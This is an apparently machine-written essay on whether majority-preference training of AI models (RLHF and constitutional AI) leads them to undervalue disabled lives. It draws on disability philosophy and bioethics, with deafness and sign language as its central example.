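# Majority preferences in AI value learning and the value of disabled lives

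## The question and the ideas it depends on

AI value learning is the practice of building an AI system's goals or standards from evidence of what people prefer or approve. The companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on it heavily. They show people pairs of possible replies, record which one each person prefers, and train the model towards the preferred kind. Most of the people who choose between the replies are not disabled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), most disabled people report a good quality of life, much better than non-disabled people estimate. Researchers call this mismatch the disability paradox. A system that learns from the non-disabled majority may also learn that majority's lower estimate of disabled people's quality of life.

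The hearing parents of a deaf baby might ask an AI model whether to raise the child with sign language. More than 90% of deaf children in the United States have hearing parents, according to *Quick Statistics About Hearing, Balance, & Dizziness*, a fact sheet from the NIDCD, the federal institute for research on deafness. It is also plausible that parents would ask a chatbot such a question. *Large Language Models for Cochlear Implant Education* (2026) had experts grade four chatbots on common questions about cochlear implants, surgically fitted devices that give many deaf people some access to sound.

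Professionals give such parents mixed answers. In *Navigating sign language learning*, a study of hearing parents in the Netherlands, many described conflicting or negative advice about signing, some of it from speech therapists who told them not to sign. Doctors often present a choice between speech and signing and leave out the option of both. *Language acquisition for deaf children* counts this omission among the medical acts that harm deaf children. The advice against signing stems from a fear that a visual language will hold back speech after an implant. Some studies support the fear, but *An approach designed to fail deaf children and their parents* cites later research that found no robust evidence that signing causes poor spoken language. Avoiding signing also carries a risk, because a child who gets neither usable sound nor signs in the early years may have no full language during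 the period when children most need one.

Part of what the parents want to know is factual, and better studies can settle it. The rest is a value judgment about how much it is worth to grow up fluent in a sign language, among people who share it. For that judgment, the model relies on its raters, the people who compared or scored replies during its training. According to the NIDCD, two or three of every 1,000 American children are born with detectable hearing loss, so a pool of 1,000 raters that mirrored the country would include about that many people deaf or hard of hearing from birth, and not all of them would sign. About 15% of American adults report some trouble hearing, but it becomes much more common with age, and many of them grew up hearing. A reply that treats signing as a fallback in case speech fails could strike nearly everyone in that pool as kind and balanced. They would then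 prefer it, and the model would learn to write it, even if no one involved bore deaf people any ill will.

### Four things a system could discount

Discounting a disabled life, or a good found in one, means giving it less value than the people who live that life report. The term covers several failings, and a system can have one without another.

One failure is not respecting a disabled person's equal moral worth, the principle that their interests and rights count for as much as anyone's. This is separate from wellbeing, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A chatbot could tell a blind man that he has the same right to treatment as any other patient, and then tell him to expect an unhappy life. It would be right about his worth but very probably wrong about his wellbeing. Conversely, a hospital's triage program could correctly predict that a patient with a painful degenerative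 disease has hard years ahead, and therefore treat the patient's death as a smaller loss. Giving the patient lower priority because of a prediction about wellbeing relies on a further moral claim, which needs its own defence.

A system can also estimate the wellbeing of a life accurately but miss particular goods within it. The National Deaf Center's *Deaf Awareness* points out that some deaf people regard themselves as members of a cultural and linguistic minority whose first language is a signed one, while others do not. Suppose the model tells the parents that deaf children raised only with speech can grow up happy. That may be true, but if the answer treats signing only as a way to convey information, it gives no weight to the language and community the child might have had.

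The last idea is how much say disabled people have in developing AI. *Deaf in AI* (2025) describes sign language technology as a field dominated by non-disabled and often non-signing people. It gives the example of the signing glove, which turns a deaf person's signs into speech but does not turn the hearing person's speech back into signs, and argues that this design assumes deaf people are not worth talking to. *Cripping AI* (2026) complains more broadly that developers often confine disabled people to supplying training data or commenting on a finished product, with little influence over how the data is collected, interpreted or used. A company that works this way could still, by luck or careful reading, produce a model that gives the parents an excellent answer. And a panel of disabled people with real power over a model might approve it even though it misjudges life with conditions none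 of them has.

### Impairment, disability and the medical and social models

An impairment is a characteristic of a body or mind, such as deafness, paraplegia or depression. People have long disputed what turns it into a disadvantage. On the medical model, the limitations disabled people face come mainly from the impairment itself, so treatment is the natural response. On the social model, they come from a society arranged without regard for people with impairments. The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, a British campaigning group, stated the strongest form of this view in 1976, writing that "it is society which disables physically impaired people". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* treats the pure versions of the two models more as ends of a range than as positions people hold. The World Health Organization's 2001 classification falls between them,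 treating disability as an interaction of health conditions, surroundings and personal factors. In 2000, John Swain and Sally French proposed an affirmative model, on which disability is a different way of living in the world, marked as much by its advantages as by its disadvantages. For the deaf baby, signing is a substitute for hearing on the medical model, while the social model directs attention to how few hearing people sign. On the affirmative model, sign language is worth having for its own sake.

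None of these models settles how well a disabled person's life goes. The mere-difference view, that being disabled does not by itself make a person worse off, needs separate argument. Defining disability as harmful would assume an answer before examining the evidence, so it is best to use "disabled people" simply for people with a lasting physical, sensory, cognitive or psychiatric impairment, whatever causes their disadvantages.

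### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. These theories differ on cases like that of a woman, deaf from birth, who has work and close friends, signs with most of them, and describes herself as content.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity, so on his view the woman's life goes well if it feels as good as she reports. Having never heard music, she misses only the pleasure it would have added. Her own account carries considerable weight because people are generally good judges of their own experience. John Stuart Mill added that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that the competent judges are people who have experienced both. By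 Mill's test, a hearing rater who has never signed is a poor judge of the woman's pleasures, and she is no better a judge of the rater's. The most competent judge would be someone who lost their hearing as an adult and then joined a signing community, and such people are rare in any pool of raters.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. If the theory counts the desires the woman actually has, she does well. Some versions instead count the desires she would have under ideal conditions, and it is debatable whether she would then want to hear. Her wishes may also be adaptive preferences, formed by adjusting to limited options and therefore a poor guide to her good. The standard example, which the philosopher Jon Elster took from Aesop, is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A theory that counts actual desires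 has trouble accommodating this concern. If a person replaces goals they cannot reach with ones they can, more of their desires come true, and on this theory their life has improved.

On an objective-list theory, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Typical lists include knowledge, achievement, deep relationships and aesthetic experience. The woman's contentment may be one item on the list, but she could be content without having the others. Whether she counts as having them depends largely on how broadly the theorist words the items. Martha Nussbaum's early lists of what a flourishing human life requires included the use of the five senses, which excluded deaf and blind people by definition. Her later wording, "being able to use the senses, to imagine, to think, to reason", includes them. Philosophers disagree about the result even when the wording is broad.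 Daniel Brock argued that serious impairments tend to prevent people from taking part in valuable activities, even if they are satisfied, whereas Campbell, Nyholm and Walter argued that prominent forms of impairment are compatible with achievement, happiness, knowledge and rewarding relationships.

On the desire theory, the deaf woman's wellbeing depends on her own desires. A rater who chooses between two paragraphs about deafness is usually somebody else, and is expressing a preference about text. The theory therefore does not directly support training a system on raters' preferences. Their choices can be evidence about how her life goes or votes on what the model should write, but in neither role do they make her life go better or worse.

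### How an AI model learns from people

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of human writing. At this stage it tends to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including harmful ones. The model therefore learns from what people have written about deafness, pitying or otherwise, before any rater judges its output.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in four steps. First, raters compare several replies to the same prompt. If more than one rater has judged the same replies, the developers combine their answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, on the results to predict which replies people would favour and to score any reply, including those no human has read. Finally, they adjust the original model until it produces high-scoring replies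 more often. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but they depend on raters just as much.

The raters are typically crowdworkers. OpenAI screened for raters who agreed with one another at a high rate, 76%, when it trained GPT-3, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025); researchers at Anthropic saw 63% agreement among theirs. Screening for agreement removes careless raters, but it can also remove someone who disagrees because they know something the others do not, as a deaf signer would when judging replies to the parents. Developers commonly settle the remaining disagreements by majority vote or averaging, and Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *"Label from Somewhere"* that the finished system comes to approximate what "most people" prefer. The usual training technique also favors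 majority preferences, because its underlying formula, the Bradley-Terry model, treats pooled comparisons from many raters as if they came from one person with a single scale of values and some random error.

Another approach is constitutional AI, introduced by researchers at Anthropic in 2022, in which people write a list of principles and an AI model applies them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages. The model first revises its own replies using principles from the list. Then a separate model compares pairs of replies against the principles, and its choices train the reward model in place of a human rater's. The process still depends on human judgement, but at an earlier point, when people write the principles. The 2022 team described its own drafting as "fairly ad-hoc". A principle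 such as "respect disabled people" might do a good deal to support equal worth. It would not specify how much a signing community is worth to a child, so the judging model would have to rely on what it had already learned from its training text and from earlier raters. The issue has become more pressing as developers replace human raters with AI judges, a shift that Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) noted in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 research papers. Most of those papers never defined values and used preferences in their place.

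Developers seldom state what the raters' judgements are for, and Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about some fact or about what the community thinks. Or they may have authority, like a small legislature whose decisions bind the designers even when the designers disagree. For the parents' question, the raters' role affects whom a developer should recruit. If they supply evidence about what signing adds to a life, the developer should look for people who know, especially deaf adults who sign. If they act as a legislature, their standing comes from being a representative sample of the population, which would include hardly any deaf people. Coyne allows that a developer might give a minority's answers extra weight on either account, in the first case because the minority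 is better informed and in the second because it has a claim to fair treatment.

### The question in its exact form

Does pooling people's preferences lead AI systems to discount disabled lives systematically, and if so, is that an error?

"Systematically" means that the misjudgements err in the same direction across many questions. Random mistakes would partly cancel out. Two results give some reason to expect a bias of some kind, though neither is about disabled people in particular. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency was biased in one direction, and that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly. "Pooling" matters as well,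 because a model that describes deafness as a tragedy may have learned to do so in pretraining, in which case a fairer way of combining raters' answers would remove only part of the problem.

Finding that models discount disabled lives would leave the second half of the question open. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that nobody can work out what ought to be done just by studying what people do or believe, since they could be mistaken. This counts against defending a model's low rating of deaf lives on the ground that most people share it. The argument doesn't show that the minority is right either, since its members can also be mistaken.

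What counts as an error depends on what the system has discounted. If a model gives a deaf child's interests less weight than a hearing child's, the objection is moral, and survey data can't answer it. An estimate of wellbeing can be checked more easily, at least by those who trust people's reports about their own lives. A hedonist has good reason to trust them, while an objective-list theorist may be reluctant. If raters place a low value on a particular good, such as a signing community, it matters whether they have never encountered it or know it well and still value it less, because only the first is clearly ignorance. People who had no say in shaping a model may have a legitimate complaint even if all its answers are right.

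## The case that majority preferences will devalue disabled lives

The worry that AI systems will discount disabled lives can take the form of a short argument.

1. Most people who are not disabled misjudge how well disabled people's lives go, and miss some of the goods in them.
2. Their misjudgements run mostly in one direction: they rate those lives too low.
3. A system that learns from pooled preferences copies the judgements that most of its raters share.
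4. Therefore such a system will discount disabled lives and some of the goods in them, and will be mistaken to do so.

The second premise matters because pooling cancels out random errors but not shared ones. Suppose, for illustration, that deaf people's wellbeing is 8 out of 10 and hearing raters must guess this figure. If their guesses scatter evenly around 8, the average of a large pool will be close to 8, even if few raters are right. If their guesses scatter around 5, enlarging the pool only brings the average closer to 5. Adding three deaf raters who answer 8 to 997 hearing raters who average 5 would raise the average to just 5.009.

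Surveys test premises 1 and 2 by comparing disabled people's ratings of their own lives with other people's guesses. Philosophers who distrust the self-ratings deny that a gap between the two shows that the outsiders are mistaken. The mathematics of reward models tests premise 3. Health economists have been turning the general public's preferences into numbers for decades, so their record shows whether the whole argument has held in another field. Audits of AI models test the conclusion directly, though a model that rates disabled lives too low may have learned to do so in pretraining.

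Premise 3 also assumes that raters' beliefs about disabled lives affect which replies they choose. A rater who privately thinks paralysis is worse than death may still prefer a warm, hopeful reply because the gloomy one seems rude. A model trained on such choices would learn to be polite, and its low estimate of disabled lives might appear only where politeness gives no guidance, such as in a question about which of two patients to treat.

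### Misjudgement in medicine and bioethics

Disability scholars built much of the case for the first two premises in disputes with bioethicists. The philosopher Ron Amundson called the belief that being disabled makes a life go worse the "Standard View". In *Disability, Ideology, and Quality of Life: A Bias in Biomedical Ethics* (2005), he credits disability rights activists, not philosophers, with constructing the central concepts for thinking about disability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, until recently writers assumed that disability was harmful more often than they argued for it. Raters could easily make the same assumption without noticing.

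The bioethicist Adrienne Asch examined prenatal testing for impairments, where the assumption has large effects. Asch (1999), in *Prenatal diagnosis and selective abortion*, urged health professionals to re-examine their beliefs about life with the conditions these tests detect. She cited data on disabled children and their families as evidence that disability does not rule out a satisfying life, and she argued that inadequate social arrangements cause many of the problems people blame on impairments. Prospective parents often know little about a condition before the diagnosis, so they can come to share a clinician's gloomy view of it. Wasserman and Asch (2006), in *The Uncertain Rationale for Prenatal Disability Screening*, went further and argued that screening itself promotes negative attitudes to disabled people.

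Outsiders' estimates of wellbeing affect the treatment of disabled adults too. In *If Not Now, Then When*, Mukherjee, Tarsney and Kirschner discuss Michael Hickson, a disabled Black man whose doctor's recorded remarks about his quality of life seemed to play a large part in decisions about his care. Some bioethicists saw a familiar story of prejudice, while others saw a question of whether further treatment was futile, so the case is disputed evidence that a low estimate of his wellbeing decided his treatment.

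An exchange between the lawyer Harriet McBryde Johnson and the Princeton philosopher Peter Singer comes closer to the question about AI. Johnson had a muscle-wasting disease and used a power wheelchair. Singer held that the law should let parents end the lives of some severely disabled newborns. He argued as a preference utilitarian, someone who thinks we should satisfy as many preferences as possible. In *Unspeakable Conversations*, Johnson (2003) describes asking him why his proposal covered only disabled babies. Part of his answer was that both biological and adoptive parents prefer healthy babies. Johnson objected to basing life-and-death decisions on preferences shaped by prejudice. She believed that mixed-race babies were about as hard to place for adoption as disabled ones, and she argued that a law letting parents kill them would endorse racism. Singer agreed that this would be horrible,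 but replied that preferring a non-disabled child is reasonable in a way that preferring a white one is not, because disability makes a person "worse off".

On Singer's own account, then, a common preference justifies a policy only if it is reasonable, and whether this one is reasonable depends on how well disabled people's lives go. Polling more parents would not settle that. Johnson denied that disabled people were worse off in any meaningful sense. When Singer asked her to picture a disabled child on a beach watching the others play, she replied that she had had fun on beaches as a girl without standing, walking or running. Strangers in her home town made the same inference, and some told her, "If I had to live like you, I think I'd kill myself." Johnson's essay is one successful lawyer's account, so it cannot show how common the mistake is. It is better evidence of how the mistake arises,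 since both Singer and the strangers judged her life by what she plainly could not do.

### Disbelieved testimony

Johnson used to tell such strangers that she enjoyed her life, but she found it tedious and they did not want to know. Goering (2008), in *‘You Say You’re Happy, but…’*, found a similar reluctance to listen in mainstream bioethics and recommended believing disabled people by default. She meant this for people who can express a view about their quality of life, and she acknowledged that some people with very profound impairments cannot. Judgements about their lives have to rest on other evidence.

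Philosophers use Miranda Fricker's term "testimonial injustice" for this wrong, which occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, takes an example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, in which Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Tom Ripley of murder and Herbert Greenleaf dismisses her suspicion with a remark about female intuition. Fricker explains that hearers use stereotypes as a shortcut because they have to decide quickly whom to believe. Some stereotypes are reliable, but when one contains a prejudice against the speaker, the hearer may miss something true and wrongs her as a person who knows things.

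A common stereotype is that disabled people are putting a brave face on things. People who believe this take a cheerful report as a sign of coping, so it doesn't correct their low estimate of disabled people's quality of life. Raters could do the same when training a model. Suppose someone newly paralysed asks a chatbot what to expect, and the model drafts two replies. One mentions that most disabled people report a good quality of life, and the other offers sympathy for what the person has lost. A rater who thinks disabled people exaggerate their happiness may mark the first reply down as false comfort.

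Fricker's concept fits other parts of training less well. When a developer settles disagreements by majority vote, a deaf rater can lose every vote even if nobody doubts her word. Fricker allows for power that works through a whole social system without any particular person exercising it. Her example is a group whose members tend not to vote, for complex social reasons, and whose interests become politically expendable. Outvoted raters resemble that group more than they resemble Marge. Training raters to be less prejudiced would therefore help with the disbelief, but deaf raters could still be outvoted.

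### Elizabeth Barnes's mere-difference view

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has given the best-known defence of the mere-difference view. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), she starts from what she thinks most people reason, which is that disability makes life harder, so it lowers quality of life, so it makes disabled people worse off. She finds the fault in the middle step, where "quality of life" can mean either local quality of life, which concerns one area of a life at one time, such as getting around a city, or overall quality of life, which is how the life goes as a whole.

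Barnes accepts the middle step if it is about local quality, since disability does make some areas of life go worse. But then the conclusion doesn't follow, because the same trait can make other areas go better. If the step is about overall quality, she argues, the conclusion follows but the step is false. She compares disability to being gay, which also makes life harder, since gay people face stigma and a gay man cannot have a biological child with his partner. Yet most of us would hesitate to say that gay people's lives go worse on the whole. Many value being gay and find that its benefits outweigh its disadvantages, while others find it a burden. Barnes makes the same point about being female, and asks why anyone should reason differently about disability.

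Barnes takes disabled people's own accounts to show that a disability can be a local harm and an overall benefit to the same person. Rebecca Atkinson, a writer who was slowly going blind, was inclined to refuse a possible cure. She wrote that as her sight went, her other senses grew, and she could tell when someone was standing outside her field of vision. The performance artist Mary Duffy, who was born without arms, felt that her body was complete and right for her.

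One difficulty is that a kinder society would remove much of the hardship of being gay but leave much of the hardship of multiple sclerosis. Barnes replies that both involve social and intrinsic difficulties, that people greatly underestimate the social difficulties of disability, and that any difference is a matter of degree. This reply seems right for deafness but less convincing for conditions that consist largely of pain or steady decline.

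She also rejects the weaker claim that disability lowers a person's chances of a good life. She argues that averages describe what has happened to other people, and that even a real difference in averages could be due to stigma. The first argument is less convincing, because averages are ordinary evidence about a person when we have little other information about them, as is usually the case when an AI model answers a stranger.

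Critics have often attacked a stronger view than the one Barnes holds. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes (2016) answers two philosophers who think disability tends to make people worse off. She grants that some disadvantages would survive any social reform. Her own limited mobility, for example, would put her at a disadvantage in running and lifting in any society. But she denies that such disadvantages are systematically linked to lower wellbeing. She points out that Scrooge has far more options than his clerk Bob Cratchit, yet we do not assume that his life goes better. *Precis of The Minority Body*, a summary of her book, explains that physical disability could even cause some harm in every case and still be neutral in itself. She makes no claim about cognitive disabilities.

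Barnes relies on disabled people's testimony because people with no experience of disability can only reflect on it from outside. Though disabled people can be wrong about their own lives, she considers them a much better source. She is not persuaded by the suspicion that their reports reflect adaptive preferences, because it assumes that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute. Her 2016 reply adds a historical argument. In the 1950s, majorities dismissed what gay people said about their lives, and in the 1980s they dismissed what transgender people said about theirs. Those majorities were often mistaken, and their mistakes did serious harm. Barnes concludes that anyone who dismisses the disability rights movement's claims about wellbeing needs very good reasons.

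The historical examples are somewhat selective, because people tend to remember the cases where a minority was right. The point about harm is stronger, because even a moderate chance that a report is true is a reason for care if wrongly dismissing it would do great damage. Any presumption in favour of believing disabled people must also cover those who say that their disability has been devastating, as Barnes acknowledges some do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several authors who think they disagree all hold that disability is good for some people, bad for others and roughly neutral for the rest.

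The numbered argument does not depend on the mere-difference view. If deafness reduces wellbeing a little, but raters believe it reduces it a lot, they still misjudge deaf lives, and a system that copies their judgments still undervalues those lives.

### The goods that disabled people report

Disabled people reach some of these familiar goods in unfamiliar ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed, could swallow only puréed food, and needed an assistant to reposition her every 20 minutes. She ran a psychotherapy practice, made and showed her own art, and took her blender out to dinner with friends so she could eat whatever she liked, including lobster. A reader can see work, friendship and pleasure in that account without taking her word for how she felt. Wasserman and Asch argued more generally that people can achieve goods such as friendship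 and knowledge in many ways, and that most people have more ways than they need.

Other goods in disabled people's lives are harder for nondisabled people to see. Johnson wrote that disabled people have "pleasures peculiarly our own", and described the sensual pleasure of zooming through muggy streets in her power chair.

Many deaf people speak of "Deaf gain", a phrase that reverses "hearing loss" and gave a 2014 collection of essays its title. Barnes uses it for the sensory, communicative and social experiences distinctive to deaf people. She quotes Claudia Gordon, who advised the Obama White House on disability and learned through deaf education to see being deaf as "a visual approach to life which entailed visual language, visual learning". Kahane and Savulescu object that a hearing person can learn to sign, but a deaf person cannot listen to classical music. Barnes calls this simplistic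 and uninformed. The objection does show that part of the good is open to hearing people, and the hearing children of deaf parents often grow up with it. But few hearing raters have learned to sign, and training records the judgements they make, not those they would reach after years among signers.

Autistic people describe distinctive ways of paying attention and of being with others. Murray, Lesser and Lawson (2005), in *Attention, monotropism and the diagnostic criteria for autism*, proposed that autistic attention focuses intensely on a few interests at a time. Some autistic people count such absorption among their greatest pleasures, though an onlooker may see it as a narrow way to live. Many also make and keep friends differently from other people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these friendships may be just as deep. Two friends might spend an afternoon in the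 same room on separate projects, hardly speaking, and both consider it time well spent together. Milton (2012), an autistic sociologist, argued in *On the ontological status of autism* that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. If so, a non-autistic rater may be badly placed to judge the value of such an afternoon.

Johnson's essay also describes a good that comes from needing help. On the morning of her Princeton lecture, her assistant Carmen moved her limbs exactly as she instructed. Then they braided her hair together, with Johnson starting each section and Carmen pulling it tight. For Johnson, this was a way of using another person's strength to do what she wanted, though someone who prizes independence might see only incapacity. She also told Singer about a family she had known as a child, who cared lovingly for an unresponsive teenage girl and made the other children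 feel safe. He asked whether such care wouldn't be "weird" if the person could never regain consciousness, and what would become of the woman who typically has to provide it. Johnson answered that it could be "profoundly beautiful" if done right, and that society should pay people to do it. Singer was right to ask about the carer, because this good depends on how the care is arranged. Johnson had a paid assistant she trusted, and depending on an exhausted relative may be much less rewarding for both people.

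Stramondo, in *Why Bioethics Needs a Disability Moral Psychology*, follows the historian Paul Longmore in asking whether disabled people's experience gives rise to values different from those that non-disabled people have built into institutions. Interdependence is plausibly one such value, but it is distinct from the benefits of caring for someone. Bernacer (2024), in *Caring for people with disability and human growth*, argues that carers often gain happiness and a sense of purpose. An AI system could learn to value these benefits and still give no weight to what the relationship is worth to the disabled person.

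### Why an outsider may be unable to rate these goods

A hearing rater who tries to imagine being deaf will probably start from their own life and take away music, friends' voices and easy phone calls. They put nothing in place of these, because they don't sign fluently and have no deaf friends. They imagine something closer to the first week after losing their hearing than to the life of someone who has been deaf for 20 years. Barnes holds that becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled is not.

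This could explain premise 2. Ignorance alone would not produce errors in one direction, since a woman deaf from birth could overrate or underrate the pleasure of a symphony. But a hearing rater's ignorance is lopsided, because they know a good deal about what the deaf woman lacks and very little about what she has. Some popular errors are flattering, though, such as the belief that all blind people have extraordinary hearing, so only measurement can show which kind of error is more common.

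Better information would help raters judge some goods more than others. A short description can explain why Panzarino took her blender to dinner, but it is much harder to convey what it is like to think and joke in a sign language among people who share it. Barnes cites the philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) for the claim that non-disabled people poorly understand what being disabled is like, and adds that they often think they understand it. An honest rater comparing two replies about signing communities might have to admit that they don't know which is better. Pooled training usually gives that rater's guess the same weight as a judgement from experience.

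Recruiting disabled raters would only partly solve this, since many would not have the relevant condition. In *Precis of The Minority Body*, Barnes also argues that disability pride movements help disabled people understand their own experiences. A disabled person who has never encountered such a movement may describe their life in the majority's terms.

### Disability scholars on AI

Several disability scholars have applied parts of this argument to AI, though training on preferences has not been their main subject. The AI Now Institute's 2019 report *Disability, Bias, and AI* questioned whether including more disabled people in a system's data would be enough if the system still sorted people by a standard of what is normal.

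Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, tested how models designed to guide self-driving vehicles through an intersection would handle an outlier, a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models would have driven on and run her over. After their developers trained them on more examples of people in wheelchairs, the models produced the same result with greater confidence. Most wheelchair users do not travel backwards, so the extra data had strengthened the wrong prediction. This gives some support to premise 3, although the models were predicting how a person would move, not judging how well her life went.

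In *Against Technoableism* (2023), the philosopher of technology Ashley Shew uses "technoableism" for talk that promises to empower disabled people through technology while treating their bodies and minds as problems to fix. An example would be a chatbot answering the parents of a deaf baby only with news about better implants.

*Deaf in AI* and *Cripping AI* are more recent, but they are mainly about who controls the technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2026 survey of the wellbeing debate considers the debate's implications for medical research, assisted dying and healthcare priorities, but does not discuss AI. Amundson, Asch, Goering, Johnson and Barnes wrote about human listeners and institutions. Their work supports the first two premises, but the third needs separate evidence about how training combines raters' answers.

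## The case that the low rating is not a mistake

Some philosophers think that outsiders who rate disabled lives low are at least partly right. They hold the bad-difference view, that being disabled tends to make a person worse off even without prejudice or barriers. *How Disability Affects Well-being* (2025), a post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), gives Peter Singer as an example. If these philosophers are right, an AI system that learns the majority's low rating has learned something true, and raising that rating could make the system less accurate.

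The view is about how a disabled person's life compares with the life the same person would have had without the disability. Its defenders can therefore agree that a deaf woman's life is going very well and still think it would have gone slightly better if she could hear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a strong version, on which a disability almost always lowers wellbeing, from a weak one, on which it is only more likely than not to. Neither version specifies how large the loss is.

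The bad-difference view gives the raters only limited support, because they can be right that a disability lowers wellbeing and still overestimate by how much. Suppose a deaf person's wellbeing is 8 out of 10 and would have been 8.5 with hearing. The bad-difference view is true of that person, but a hearing rater who guesses 5 is three points too low. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, virtually no contemporary philosopher believes that non-disabled people's judgements accurately reflect the effect of disabilities on quality of life.

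### The loss of options

Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu argue mainly that disability tends to make a person worse off because, even apart from prejudice, it "tends to reduce one's good options", as they write in a passage that Barnes quotes. They apply this argument to deafness in their remark about signing and classical music, and add that a hearing person could even choose to give up her hearing. Daniel Brock held that a narrower range of activities also reduces self-determination, which he counted among the objective parts of wellbeing.

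Critics reply that options are hard to count. A shelf with water, two juices and three fizzy drinks offers six options, or only two if we sort them into water and sugary drinks. Deafness closes some options and opens others, such as growing up in a signing community, so the total depends partly on how finely we divide them. More choice can also make decisions harder and regret more likely. These replies are fairly convincing for deafness but less so for an illness that keeps someone in bed, because that person has plainly lost a great deal however we count.

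Wasserman and Asch's point that most people have more ways to reach a good than they need is a better reply, but it doesn't rule out a smaller disadvantage, since disabled people may have fewer ways in reserve. A sighted music lover who loses her hearing can still enjoy sunsets, while a blind one loses her main source of beauty. Philosophers discuss this as "welfare security". If they are right, a single disability is a disadvantage partly because it leaves a person more exposed to later misfortune, which a survey of how people feel today could miss.

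McMahan (2005), in *Causing Disabled People to Exist and Causing People to Be Disabled*, argues that disabilities are not all neutral. If each were neutral, he reasons, all of them together should be neutral too, and nobody could believe that of a person who lacked every ability whose absence counts as a disability. He concludes that the bad effects of disabilities largely add up, and that a single disability such as blindness may seem neutral only because other abilities compensate for it, as hearing partly does for sight.

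Another explanation of McMahan's extreme case is that a life gets much worse when the last few ways of reaching some good disappear. A town with five bridges may manage well after losing one, but losing all five would cut it off. Similarly, a blind person may live well even if their hearing never sharpens to compensate, because touch, sound and conversation already offered more pleasure than they could exhaust in one lifetime. McMahan's argument is therefore good evidence that some combinations of disabilities are bad for people, but weak evidence about deafness alone.

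### The causing-disability objection

Defenders of the bad-difference view also appeal to common moral views about causing disability. If disability is a mere difference, they argue, making someone disabled should be no worse than changing them in some other neutral way. But most people think making someone disabled would be seriously wrong, so these defenders conclude that disability is not a mere difference.

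Kahane and Savulescu describe a pregnant woman who takes thalidomide for morning sickness, knowing that it will deform her child's limbs, and another who takes an imaginary drug that will make her child deaf and blind. Singer argued in 2004 that, on the mere-difference view, pregnant women would have no need to take folic acid, which lowers the risk of spina bifida. Barnes answers that folic acid also prevents defects that kill babies before or soon after birth, and that thalidomide caused miscarriages and killed an estimated 40% of affected infants within a year. Anyone can condemn those deaths, whatever they think of disability, so the drug that causes only deafness and blindness is a better test.

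Barnes's general answer is that disabling someone can be wrong for other reasons. *Is It Bad to Be Disabled?* (Andrić and Wündisch 2015) discusses a case from her 2014 paper in which a worker plays carelessly with a laser and blinds a colleague. The worker has interfered in the colleague's life without justification, which would be wrong even if the colleague ended up just as well off. He has also imposed transition costs, which are the pain and upheaval of becoming disabled rather than of being disabled.

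In *Disability, Transition Costs, and the Things That Really Matter*, Ness and Barclay (2023) explain why these costs can last for years. Newly disabled people tend to dwell on what they have lost. The goods of their new life often require skills that take time to learn, such as signing or reading braille. When someone goes blind, the brain also needs time to reassign areas that once handled sight to touch and hearing.

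Ness and Barclay use this account to answer another of Kahane and Savulescu's cases. A bystander sees someone unknowingly run a serious risk of becoming disabled, could easily prevent it, and does nothing. The bystander has acted wrongly without interfering with anyone. On Ness and Barclay's account, the bystander has allowed a serious harm, but that harm is the transition to being disabled. They also accept the awkward consequence that disabling a consenting adult would be permissible if a magic crystal ball guaranteed that the person would face no transition costs or other risks.

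### Choices made before birth

Transition costs arise only when a disability disrupts an established life. Nine years before Barnes's paper, McMahan pointed out that a child disabled since before birth has no earlier plans to abandon, and that a fetus has no autonomy to violate. One might object that a prenatal injury violates the bodily integrity of the person the fetus becomes. But beneficial surgery on a fetus violates nobody's integrity, so McMahan infers that a prenatal change can do so only if the later person would have reason to object to it. If being disabled is not bad for that person, it is unclear what their objection would be.

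Ness and Barclay concede that their account of transition costs does not apply to embryos, fetuses or newborns. *Why Inflicting Disability is Wrong*, a chapter on the same dispute, agrees with Barnes that inflicting disability is wrong but finds that her two main reasons fail in several cases.

Barnes can still appeal to interference in the case of infants. She imagines a mother, Cara, who has her six-month-old baby undergo a painless procedure that will make the child disabled for life. In a second case, the baby is already disabled, and Cara chooses a treatment that removes the disability. Most people condemn the first choice and approve of the second. According to Andrić and Wündisch, Barnes holds that Cara acts wrongly in both cases because she drastically alters her child's development without justification. This is consistent, but few people would say that a parent who chose a safe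 cure for infant blindness acted wrongly. Barnes adds that others can hold the mere-difference view without agreeing with her about these cases.

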